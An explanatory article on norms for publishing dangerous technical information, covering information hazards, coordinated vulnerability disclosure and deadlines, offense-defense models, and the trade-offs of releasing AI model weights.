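# Norms for publishing and discussing dangerous technical information online

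## What makes technical information dangerous, and what can its holder do with it?

Technical facts such as a software flaw, a laboratory result about a virus or a hazardous ability of an AI system can help people do harm. Whoever discovers or reports such a fact has to decide how much of it to make public. Publishing detail can help an attacker, but withholding it can leave defenders, reviewers and voters uninformed. Security researchers, biologists, AI developers, online forums and news outlets have each developed mostly informal norms for this decision.

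Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that lets a stranger in the corridor open a wireless door lock used in several million flats. The maker could write an update but does not know about the flaw. Building managers could hand out ordinary keys in the meantime if someone warned them. Tenants would want to know immediately, but burglars could use the same information to break in. Because a message to one group may reach the others, the researcher must choose whom to tell, in what order, and in how much detail.

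CERT/CC is a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates reports of software flaws. Its guidance, *Disclosure Choices*, reduces a researcher's decisions to two recurring questions: what to do with knowledge of a flaw, and "Who else needs to know what, and when?" The researcher's work is finished when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody".

### How true information does harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general problem in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as "a risk that arises from the dissemination or the potential ..." which may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition covers only true information, so it excludes a false report that a carcinogenic drug is safe. Such a report can kill people, but the remedy is to publish the truth.

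The definition also covers only harm. Bostrom catalogued the harms information can do, but declined to judge how common or serious they are or how they compare with its benefits. Calling something an information hazard therefore does not settle whether to publish it. Bostrom counts film spoilers as hazards, and holds that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, points out that an information hazard is a risk, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be one even if the technology later proves safe. The term also covers facts that could harm other people, although some people think it covers only facts that harm the person who learns them. When nobody can name a specific reason to expect harm, the group prefers "potential information hazard", so that "information hazard" doesn't end up applying to all of biology.

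Bostrom sorted the hazards partly by how information travels, and a school exam can illustrate four of these routes. A leaked answer key is a data hazard because the harm comes from the specific answers. A rumour that the teacher reuses old questions is an idea hazard, since it contains no answers but lets a diligent pupil work out the rest. A template hazard arises when pupils see a classmate skip revision and still pass, and copy the habit without anyone explaining it. If last year's paper has been in the school library all along, a notice forbidding pupils to read it creates an attention hazard, which is the risk of pointing people to a dangerous idea or fact, even one already public.

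Bostrom's own examples are more serious. They include dangerous data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and dangerous ideas, such as using nuclear fission to power a bomb. Sometimes just showing that something can be done makes others more likely to imitate it.

Attention hazards are the least intuitive of the four because the information is not secret. Bostrom explains that an adversary has to search through a vast number of possible ways to do harm, and public discussion of the worst ones shortens that search. Clumsy suppression can have the same effect. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom considers rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) give two more serious cases. They write that Western powers' public renunciation of biological weapons led Japan to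 think such weapons were useful, and that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. Both are claims about motive, which is hard to prove, and Lewis and colleagues take them from a history of weapons programmes and a magazine profile.

Much of this information is dual-use, meaning usable for both beneficial and harmful purposes. Lewis and colleagues see no clear line in biology between a blacklist of harmful facts and everything else. Uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do harm that comes from a piece of information or a tool, matters more than the topic. Lewis and colleagues advise asking what a fact adds to what is already widely available. Many harmful projects need several pieces of knowledge, and the piece that is hardest to find carries the greatest hazard. That piece may be tacit knowledge, the skill that comes with practice and that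 written instructions do not convey.

The danger also depends on the resources of whoever is likely to misuse the information. Only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge of how to do it, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in banking software. The danger can also grow after publication if a technique needed to misuse the information becomes cheap.

### How much detail: several choices in one

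The researcher with the faulty lock can disclose or withhold at least five separate things. The first is that some wireless lock is unsafe. The second is the kind of danger, in this case that strangers can get in rather than that the battery runs flat. The third is where the flaw is, in this maker's current model. The fourth is how the flaw works, or what goes wrong when the lock checks a signal. The fifth is a ready-made program that opens the door. Security researchers call this an exploit, which is a working method or program that takes advantage of a software flaw.

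These choices do not have to be made in order. Google Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, now publishes the existence and rough location of a flaw while holding back its nature. Under a trial policy announced by Willis (2025), the team names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the details will come out, all within about a week of telling the vendor. The aim is to alert companies that build the vendor's code into their own products and will have to pass on the fix. Willis called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", reasoning that nobody is surprised that complex software has flaws.

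That is probably true of a single notice, but the running list is a little more informative. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* showed 25 open reports against one component of one company's software, which at least hints at where to look. The argument also applies less well to fields where experts doubt that something is possible at all, because there the announcement itself is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

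Technical information can also fall between an explanation and a tool. Project Zero often publishes a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates a flaw. According to Google Project Zero (2019), attackers can almost never use this code as is, because a real attack usually requires chaining several flaws and doing much more work. Defenders can use the code to check a fix or decide which update to install first.

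Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, distinguish an AI model's code, its training data and its weights, the numerical values it acquires in training. The code alone may be enough for reviewers to judge what the developers contributed. With the code and the data, a competent person with enough computing power can build an equivalent model. The code and the weights together make up the finished model, and anyone who has both can alter it, remove its safeguards and pass it on.

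A developer can also let people use a model online without letting them download it. Google DeepMind lets anyone use an online version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins, and lets users who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation download the weights.

### From silence to full publication

The holder of a dangerous fact combines these choices about detail with choices about audience and timing. The main options, applied to the lock, look like this:

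| Option | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| Silence | Tells nobody |
| Private warning | Tells the maker, who may quietly tell its customers, and publishes nothing |
| Coordinated disclosure | Tells those who can fix the flaw first and publishes later, usually by a deadline |
| Redacted paper | Publishes the finding and advice for tenants, and leaves out the method |
| Tiered access | Gives the public a summary, building managers a list of affected models, and vetted testers the method |
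| Staged release | Announces the flaw now with reasons for the delay, and adds detail as locks receive the update |
| Full disclosure | Publishes the flaw with its technical detail at once, without waiting for a fix |

Vendors that fear bad press may prefer to keep a flaw secret, as may finders who hope nobody else will notice it. CERT/CC observes that it is hard to establish how often such flaws go unnoticed, because they are by definition hidden. Warning customers privately can work if the vendor can reach all of them, but this is seldom practical for open-source or widely deployed software.

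Governments now recommend coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, for software. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. It recommends that suppliers publish a policy for receiving reports and set time frames for fixing and disclosing flaws. It advises against blanket non-disclosure agreements. It also advises against silent fixes, which are updates whose release notes omit the flaw, because users are far less likely to install such updates.

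Coordination usually involves an embargo, an agreement among the people who know about a flaw early to say nothing until a set date. The agencies warn that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw themselves, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. Google Project Zero has seen that when vendors share its reports under embargo, leaks become more likely and fixes take longer. By default, it refuses to give its reports to third parties.

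Publishing a paper with the dangerous details removed suits a field in which no vendor can issue a fix. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, written for the research organisation RAND, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) propose scoring each project for the likelihood and severity of misuse. Projects with the lowest risk go ahead without restriction. At the middle level, researchers publish their results without the methods or sensitive datasets. Above that, they share results only with selected people who need them, and at the highest level they do not do the research. Not doing the research prevents its results from leaking, but researchers can choose this option only if they foresee the hazard.

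Tiered access means giving different audiences different amounts of detail, with the most sensitive part reserved for vetted people. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a case that combined tiered access with coordination and delay. Company researchers found that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that the screening systems of DNA-synthesis firms missed them. They worked confidentially with partners for 10 months to improve screening, and held back publication until the improvements were in wide use. Some of the officials and biosecurity experts they consulted wanted everything published so that the work could be repeated, while others urged restraint.

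When the paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, the sensitive data and code went to IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit. To get access, applicants give their identity, affiliation and purpose, an expert committee reviews the request, and those approved sign a non-disclosure agreement. Carter and Butchello insist that criteria for such schemes should not shut out legitimate researchers in unusual circumstances.

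Staged release can be combined with any of these. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) would let researchers tell readers immediately that they are withholding material and why, then release it when the risk has fallen or safeguards exist.

Full disclosure also has serious defenders. According to CERT/CC, they argue that it lets users learn the full extent of the problem, demand action from the vendor and protect themselves, and lets other researchers confirm the flaw. Some open-source projects handle their own flaws in the open to get as much review of the fix as possible.

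### The presumption of openness

In these communities, restricting information, rather than sharing it, usually needs a justification. *Dual dual-use research of concern* (Satyanarayana, 2011) quotes the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who held that secrecy "strikes at the very root of what science is". One practical reason for openness is that nobody can test a claim whose evidence is missing. Defenders also need detail, though whether they gain more from it than attackers do varies from case to case.

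Openness also keeps institutions accountable. Bostrom cites Arthur Kantrowitz, an advocate of openness in national security, who argued that insiders owe much of their power to their access to secrets and so come to see publication as a threat. Credit is another reason to publish. Lewis and colleagues note that universities seldom grant tenure for papers the author chose not to publish. For the public, this is the weakest reason, since researchers earn credit whether or not publication helps. Bostrom adds a subtler reason, which is that norms of truthful reporting are fragile and convenient exceptions may weaken them.

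People depart from the presumption mainly because they might make a large mistake that they cannot undo. A developer who releases a model in full, for example, can probably never retrieve it. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard should usually make people more careful, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. They also warn that secrecy can slow the response to an emergency and leave well-meaning people to stumble into the same danger.

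Recent proposals try to avoid the dilemma by splitting up the information. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, suggest access-controlled repositories for the dangerous subset of biological research. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* favours redaction, delay and tiered access over blanket restrictions. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported sharing general insights widely but reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. These sources agree closely, but only about what ought to work.

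### Norms and secrecy laws

States can also restrict information by law. They can classify it or require a licence to export it, as the Dutch government tried to do with influenza research, and they can punish people who disobey. Democracies have mostly avoided using these powers on basic science. In 1985 the US government concluded that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and Germany's constitution protects freedom of research.

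Most decisions about dangerous detail therefore depend on informal norms, such as a company's disclosure policy, a journal's editorial practice, a forum's rules or a researcher's conscience. Law has a limited influence on these norms. Anti-hacking statutes can expose well-meaning researchers to legal threats, so CISA and its partners urge suppliers to offer "safe harbor", a promise to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires suppliers to have a disclosure policy.

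An informal norm binds only those who accept it. If five people independently find the flaw in the door lock and four decide to wait for the update, the fifth can still publish the flaw immediately. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can act alone, the person who is most overoptimistic about the consequences decides for everyone.

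## When does publishing help defenders more than attackers?

Anyone who finds the door-lock flaw and is free to publish it still has to predict whether burglars or tenants would gain more. Programmers often say that there is no security through obscurity, which favors publishing, while the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" favors secrecy. Since 2004 scholars have built models to try to work out when each slogan is right.

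### How often an attacker can try

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on privacy and computer security in the Clinton White House, tried to reconcile the slogans in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). As Cybersecurity Wiki summarises the article, Swire weighs two effects. Disclosure may help attackers by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed. It may also help defenders, by showing them how to fix the weakness or by alerting more of them to it. Rating each effect as low or high gives four cases, which Swire calls paradigms:

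| Paradigm | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source | Low | High | Programmers publish their code, and outsiders find and fix its faults |
| Military | High | Low | An army hides the position of its land mines |
| Information Sharing | High | High | Banks warn one another about a new fraud |
| Public Domain | Low | Low | A town publishes its street map |

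Publishing is the obvious choice in the Open Source case, and secrecy is the obvious choice in the Military case. The Information Sharing case is harder because publishing would greatly help both attackers and defenders, so defenders usually try to share the information only among themselves. In the Public Domain case, there is little security reason to hide anything.

Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of the theory, compares a pit covered with leaves to a hidden camera to explain what puts a fact in one case rather than another. The pit may well catch the first trespasser. If that trespasser survives and radios the location to friends, the pit is useless unless the owner keeps filling in old pits and digging new ones. A burglar can walk past the hidden camera many times and learn nothing.

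Secrecy therefore loses value as attacks become more numerous and as attackers learn more from each one and share what they learn. Swire listed these features in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), written for a mailing list of security researchers. Mass-market software has all of them. An attacker can buy a copy, probe it at home thousands of times at almost no cost, and post the results online. Firewalls and encryption methods are similar. In *Security & Obscurity* (2004), Swire concluded that openness is far more likely to be right for networked computers than for traditional physical defences, though he would still keep passwords secret.

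In the model, how much publishing helps defenders depends on who they are. An army knows who its soldiers are and can order them to change a defence, so it gains little by publishing. A software company can't give orders to its millions of users or tell them apart from attackers, so it may have to warn everyone.

Swire did not think that disclosure always helps defenders more than attackers, even for software. The open-source position assumes that disclosure barely helps attackers, improves the design of defences, and spreads those defences to other people. Swire argued that at least one of these assumptions often fails. He compared the belief that attackers already know about every flaw to the strongest version of the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that share prices already reflect all information, public or private.

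In *Swire on Disclosure*, the security specialist Adam Shostack (2004) thought the comparison too demanding, since attackers need only enough information to break in. He added that outsiders can hardly judge how well the underground market in such information works, and that Swire underrated how hard it is to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. A defender who guesses too low will rely on a secret that attackers already know. Swire agreed that this is often hard to estimate, and that there is less reason to withhold the rest of the information if attackers can manage with part of it.

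Another critic, Barry Fitzgerald, argued that the two camps disagree less than Swire supposed. Open-source advocates claim a right to inspect programs that people have received, and an army can keep its missile designs secret without violating that right. His complaint about the labels is fair, but it does not undermine the two variables.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a later game-theoretic paper, supports Swire's emphasis on the ease of probing. In its model, a vendor discloses a flaw by releasing an update, and users decide whether it is worth the trouble of installing. Disclosure can be the best policy only when a hacker can easily search for unknown flaws. The intuition is that an update points hackers to a flaw that slow users still have, which matters less if the hackers would soon have found one anyway.

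### What a deadline does to the vendor

Swire's model helps someone decide whether to publish, but a finder of software flaws usually has to decide when. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model this as a decision by a "social planner", an idealised body acting for the public, much as CERT/CC does. The planner sets a protected period during which the flaw stays secret. The vendor knows the deadline and decides when to release a patch.

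The planner wants to minimise social cost, the total cost to everyone, including users' losses from attacks and the vendor's spending on the patch. The vendor minimises its own costs, so it typically releases the patch later than would be best for society. The planner shortens the protected period to get the patch released sooner.

In a simplified example with invented figures, a patch costs the vendor £200,000 if it takes eight weeks, and halving the time doubles the cost. Users lose £100,000 a week while the flaw is secret, because some attackers find it themselves, and £400,000 a week while it is public and unpatched. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses through compensation and lost sales.

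With no deadline, the vendor takes eight weeks to finish the patch, which costs it £400,000. Finishing in four weeks would cost the vendor £100,000 more but save users £400,000. If the planner announces that the details will come out after four weeks, delay becomes expensive for the vendor too, and it finishes the patch on the day of the deadline.

| Policy | Patch arrives after | Cost to the vendor | Cost to everyone |
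|---|---|---|---|
| Secret until patched | 8 weeks | £0.4 million | £1.0 million |
| Publish after four weeks | 4 weeks | £0.5 million | £0.8 million |
| Publish immediately | 4 weeks | £0.8 million | £2.0 million |

In this example, immediate publication leaves users exposed for the full four weeks without producing the patch any sooner. A deadline uses the threat of publication to pressure the vendor, and ideally the vendor always meets it.

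Arora and colleagues find that giving vendors more time does not always lead to a better patch, though vendors often say they need it. They also consider work-arounds, the precautions users can take before a patch exists. When some users have work-arounds, the planner can set a shorter deadline. But this can raise the total cost, because the users who protect themselves may leave the others worse off.

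*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* found that disclosure speeds up patches, which gives the theory some support. But real deadlines are cruder than the planner's, because the person setting one seldom knows what the patch will cost or how much users are losing, and often applies the same number of days to every flaw.

### Whether a fix exists and can spread

A disclosure deadline achieves much less if nobody can write a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, extended the comparison of attackers and defenders from software to research in general. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress.

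Shevlane and Dafoe first consider whether attackers would get the knowledge even without publication, either by discovering it or by hearing of it from another attacker. They call this counterfactual possession. They then consider whether attackers could use the knowledge. Some papers contain everything needed to do harm, while others are useless without expensive equipment and much further knowledge.

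Together these factors imply that publication is most useful to people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who they are depends on the form of the information. A deep theoretical insight mainly helps experts who had nearly found it themselves. Program code helps less skilled people, since an expert could rebuild it from the paper. A model's trained weights help those who cannot afford to train their own.

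Defenders need a solution as well as information about the danger. Publication helps them more if it prompts many people to work on a fix, and if an effective fix is possible and can be distributed cheaply. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and defenders do not know which one matters. It is less useful when there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, because defenders probably know about it already. Publishing defensive knowledge can also help attackers, since the design of a detector may show them how to evade it.

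Software does well on these tests because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Physical locks do much worse. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and acknowledged that no simple countermeasure short of giving up master keys was fully effective. Locksmiths called publishing the method irresponsible, but the researcher came from computer security, where people are used to easy fixes.

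Whether publishing research on a pathogen helps defenders more than attackers depends on the disease. It may help if researchers can develop a treatment in a reasonable time, but some viruses, such as Shevlane and Dafoe's example of HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against. Publishing is less helpful to defenders in nuclear engineering, since a centrifuge design helps a country make a bomb but does not help its neighbour build a better bunker.

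Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI research to differ from software security because much AI misuse exploits social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited the habit of trusting a familiar voice, which is useful and impossible to change quickly. Telling people to trust voices less would also make them doubt genuine callers.

Automatic detection of AI output is only a partial defence. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that generates fake news articles, and a detector for them. When they filtered out the articles the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many new examples. A detector for cloned voices might also have to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people.

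Publishing may also help attackers more than it helps defenders of online platforms. Facebook, for example, employs many AI researchers and could probably have reached a published insight on its own, while many fraudsters could not. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research that could be misused would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security.

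Their argument fits impersonation and fake text better than it fits AI systems that find software flaws. Vendors can patch those flaws, so the usual case for disclosure applies as long as vendors can keep up with the discoveries.

### Would attackers find out anyway?

People who favour publication often argue that attackers would find out anyway, which is truer of some attackers than others. A state running a disinformation campaign may employ researchers who could reproduce an AI result, but a petty fraudster does not. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore insist on considering all likely wrongdoers, not only the most capable. The argument also depends on what attackers would have to work out for themselves, since many people can rebuild a model from a good paper but far fewer could have had the paper's original idea.

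A related argument for publishing is that another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think that researchers should ignore this possibility and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise every team can excuse itself by pointing to the others. This advice is good for writing a norm, but less helpful to a researcher whose rivals have already decided to publish. If the result is certain to appear next week, holding it back for longer than that adds no protection.

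Every version of the argument depends on timing. Publishing helps attackers more if they would otherwise have found out in five years than if they would have found out tomorrow, and defenders may need time too. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models these delays for a developer deciding whether to release the weights of an AI model that can help with both attack and defence.

Commey divides users into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, may be able to steal a model's weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model. Defenders include the many people who maintain software with few resources and often don't have these options. Opportunists would misuse a model that was easy to get, but are unlikely to find a substitute.

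Each group has an acquisition rate, which is how quickly its members would obtain an adequate substitute if the developer withheld the model. Commey assumes that this rate is constant, so a rate of 0.70 a year means an average wait of 1/0.70 years, or about 17 months. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, its acquisition rate is the sum of the rates for each route.

The benefit of release to each group follows in a few steps:

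1. Divide the time until some future date into n short intervals. In each interval, someone who still lacks a substitute has a chance of about rate × time / n of getting one.
2. The chance of missing out in every interval is (1 − rate × time / n) to the power n. As the intervals become shorter, this approaches exp(−rate × time).
3. If the developer withholds the model, the chance of having a substitute by that date is therefore 1 − exp(−rate × time).
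4. If the developer releases the model immediately, Commey's basic version assumes that everyone has access, so the chance is 1.
5. The access that release adds is the difference, 1 − [1 − exp(−rate × time)], which equals exp(−rate × time).

Commey multiplies this by the usefulness of the model to each group. If it is equally useful to all of them, the paper's baseline rates give these results after one year:

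| Group | Rate per year | Access without release | Access that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Opportunists | Near 0 | Near 0 | Nearly 1 |

The rates are illustrative assumptions, not estimates. They show how withholding a model could delay defenders more than it delays the adversaries it is meant to stop.

This does not by itself favour release, because opportunists gain the most access. If each unit of access lets defenders prevent as much harm as it lets sophisticated adversaries cause, the defenders' gain is larger by 0.11. Harm from opportunists outweighs that advantage if each unit of access lets them do more than about 11 per cent as much harm as it lets sophisticated adversaries do. The table also omits the downside of making an irreversible decision.

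Other assumptions can reverse even the comparison between defenders and sophisticated adversaries. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and adversaries at only 0.2, release adds 0.22 for defenders and 0.82 for adversaries after a year. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders but still gain more from release because the model is five times as useful to them. A hostile state, however, may already have an equivalent model. Withholding then does not reduce that state's ability, so the case for withholding depends on stopping other people or avoiding an irreversible loss.

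### When a head start works

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders before releasing it to everyone. This resembles coordinated disclosure of a software flaw. The head start works only if defenders put protection in place before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute.

Commey gives the probability that defenders win the race before their head start runs out as d/(d + a) × [1 − exp(−(d + a) × length)], where d is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, a is the adversaries' acquisition rate, and length is the length of the head start. The fraction d/(d + a) is the chance that defenders would win with no time limit. The second factor lowers that chance because the head start may run out before either side finishes.

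In Commey's baseline, defenders take about five months on average to deploy protection (a rate of 2.5 a year). A one-year head start works about 70 per cent of the time and a three-month one about 42 per cent. No head start works more than 72 per cent of the time. If defenders are slow (a rate of 0.5) and adversaries fast (a rate of 4), even an unlimited head start works only 11 per cent of the time. In that case, faster deployment helps more than a longer embargo.

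The formula describes one typical deployment, so a developer must also consider how many defenders are in the early group. The formula leaves out leaks from that group and patches that do not work.

Commey also compared release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, a head start in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These figures are not probabilities that each policy is right, and the ranking depends heavily on the analyst's inputs. Controlled access was best in only 7.7 per cent of cases when Commey used narrow input ranges, but in 32.3 per cent with wide ones.

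### Two invented cases

Suppose the wireless lock installs updates over the internet. Anyone can buy one and test it at home, so by Swire's criteria the flaw is unlikely to stay secret. The maker can fix it, and a deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry. Tenants also get the fix without doing anything, which satisfies Shevlane and Dafoe's main condition for publishing.

Suppose burglars would rediscover the flaw at a rate of 0.5 a year, while the update reaches a typical door in two months on average (a rate of 6 a year). By Commey's formula, a four-month head start has about an 82 per cent chance of protecting that door in time. Immediate publication would give burglars the method before any door had the update. Coordinated disclosure is clearly better here, although about one door in seven would still lack the update when the details came out.

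Now suppose a packaging engineer discovers how to open and reseal the tamper-evident caps on most bottled medicines without leaving a mark. Criminals can also buy these bottles and practise on them, so this secret may not last either. But defenders can do much less with the information, because manufacturers would need years to introduce a new cap, and the old bottles would stay in shops and bathroom cabinets. A publication deadline might make manufacturers start sooner, but if they missed it, publishing would mainly harm their customers.

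The Goldilocks zone is wide because few people would discover this method themselves but many could follow instructions. Most potential poisoners are opportunists in Commey's sense, and publishing the method would give them nearly all of the ability at once. A head start for defenders would probably fail even against organised criminals. If a new cap reached a typical shelf at a rate of 0.2 a year and criminals found the method at a rate of 0.1 a year, a two-year head start would get the cap there first only about 30 per cent of the time.

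The engineer should tell manufacturers, medicines regulators and pharmacies, and keep the method from the public even after a deadline has passed. Pharmacies could move bottles behind the counter in the meantime. It is harder to decide whether to tell the public that the caps are unreliable. If warned, customers could be more careful, but a poisoner would learn that a method exists. The models include this trade-off, but resolving it requires an estimate of how many people would go looking for the method.

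### What nobody has measured

The most important inputs to these models are mostly guesses. Swire and Shostack agreed that it is hard to know how much attackers learn from each attempt. Commey lists six quantities that remain unmeasured for AI models:

- how long sophisticated adversaries need to obtain an adequate substitute by any route
- how long defenders need to obtain one legally, and what it costs them
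- how long defenders take to turn access into working protection
- how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra protection comes from letting more people take part, and whether access is easier to turn into attack or defence
- how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems

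The UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that leading downloadable models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Commey points out that a gap between release dates does not measure how long a particular group needs to obtain a model and use it. A small hospital, for example, may be unable to run a model that anyone can download.

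*Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, who argues that AI systems now find exploitable flaws at unprecedented speed and calls for faster repair. If attackers rediscover flaws sooner, secrecy protects users for less time. But if repairs do not speed up as well, publishing earlier exposes more people who have no patch. In the door-lock example, if burglars rediscovered the flaw as fast as the updates arrived, the chance that a four-month head start protects a typical door would fall from 82 to 49 per cent. An unlimited embargo could raise it only to 50 per cent.

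## Why do security researchers publish flaws after a deadline, and does the deadline still work?

For decades, security researchers have tried to get flaws fixed before others find them, usually by setting a fixed date for publication. In 2026, AI tools that find flaws and write exploits made it much harder to rely on a flaw staying secret until that date, but vendors still need the pressure of a deadline.

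### How the deadline became normal

In the 1990s, people who reported a flaw privately often got no reply, and some got legal threats. Space Rogue, then a member of the well-known hacker group L0pht, recalls in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (2026) that vendors routinely ignored reports and treated the people who sent them as the enemy.

Some researchers turned to full disclosure, posting flaws with all the technical detail on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993. A vendor that had ignored a private report now had worried customers asking for a patch, but attackers read the same lists. Filippo Valsorda, who formerly led the security team for Google's Go programming language, writes in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that it took this movement to show the industry how unreasonable its threats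 were.

Coordinated disclosure was a compromise that gave vendors time to write a patch and let researchers publish if vendors wasted that time. In 2000 CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish flaws 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not a patch existed. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, first issued in 2014, covers how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories, but does not set a number of days before publication.

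Google Project Zero, which also started in 2014, made 90 days the best-known deadline. Suppose the team reports the door-lock flaw on 1 March. If the maker has no patch by 30 May, Project Zero publishes the details, though a maker that has nearly finished can ask for up to 14 more days. If the maker releases a patch on 10 May, Project Zero waits until 9 June to give tenants 30 days to install it. If burglars are already using the flaw, the maker gets only 7 days, until 8 March.

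In 2022 Google's Project Zero reported that vendors had fixed 93 per cent of the 376 flaws it sent them between 2019 and 2021. Over those three years, their average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days to 52. This fits the idea that deadlines make vendors work faster, but there was no comparison group, and vendors may well respond faster to Google than to an unknown researcher.

### What reporters and maintainers owe each other

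Maintainers of open-source software receive far more requests than they can handle. Valsorda advises them to treat an ordinary bug report as a gift they can use or ignore. For years, Valsorda told new colleagues that security reports were the exception.

The reporter of a flaw gave the software's maintainer a valuable insight that few other people had, and kept quiet while the maintainer prepared a fix. In return, the maintainer would answer quickly, investigate, keep the reporter informed and give credit for the discovery. Maintainers owed this mainly to their users, whom they could not protect without the reporter's help.

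As part of the trade, suppliers promised not to take legal action against the researcher. Valsorda thinks this promise hardly matters any more in open source, because no researcher there fears prosecution for reporting a flaw. Space Rogue is less sure that the old hostility has gone, and CISA evidently agrees, since it still asks suppliers to promise safe harbour.

The bargain becomes harder to keep when many organizations have to distribute a fix. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, describes this problem for PHP, the programming language behind most websites. The PHP project publishes source code, but most people install versions that Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and others build from it, and further companies build on those. For users to get the fix on the day it is announced, all of these organizations need it beforehand and have to keep it secret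 until then.

Close to 100 vendors took part in the PHP embargo of October 2026. If each had an independent 99 per cent chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all 100 would keep it was 37 per cent.

Embargoes broke long before AI tools were any good. jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* lists several cases. The OpenBSD project published its fix for KRACK, a set of flaws in Wi-Fi, without waiting for other vendors. In November 2023 Phoenix Technologies accidentally published its advisory eight days early on LogoFAIL, a set of flaws in the software that starts a computer. In January 2018 companies had to announce the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown six days early because, according to Space Rogue, outsiders had begun to work out what the flaws were.

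### What researchers had measured before AI tools

The best evidence on how vendors respond to publication comes from the early 2000s. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a company that ran a public database of flaws. They estimated that once a flaw became public, the vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects patched faster than companies that kept their code secret.

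In the kind of case the estimate describes, a vendor with a 10 per cent chance of finishing a fix in a given week would have a nearly 25 per cent chance after publication. But Arora and colleagues could not randomly choose which flaws became public, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of flaws people chose to publish.

In another study, Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang (2006) found that attacks on an already public flaw fell when the vendor patched it. If the flaw had not been public, attacks jumped after the patch and then gradually declined, presumably because attackers read the patch to learn what it repairs.

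Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș, in *Before We Knew It* (2012), studied attacks that begin before anyone has disclosed the flaw. They searched records of files downloaded by 11 million computers for malicious files that predated the disclosure of the flaws they used. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. For 11 of these, nobody had previously known about the early attacks.

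The attacks before disclosure lasted 312 days on average, so secrecy had failed to protect some people. But after disclosure, many more attackers joined the few already using the flaws, and the volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times. Both sides of the disclosure debate can cite this study, but it offers little evidence about flaws in general because it covers only 18, all of which attackers had found before disclosure.

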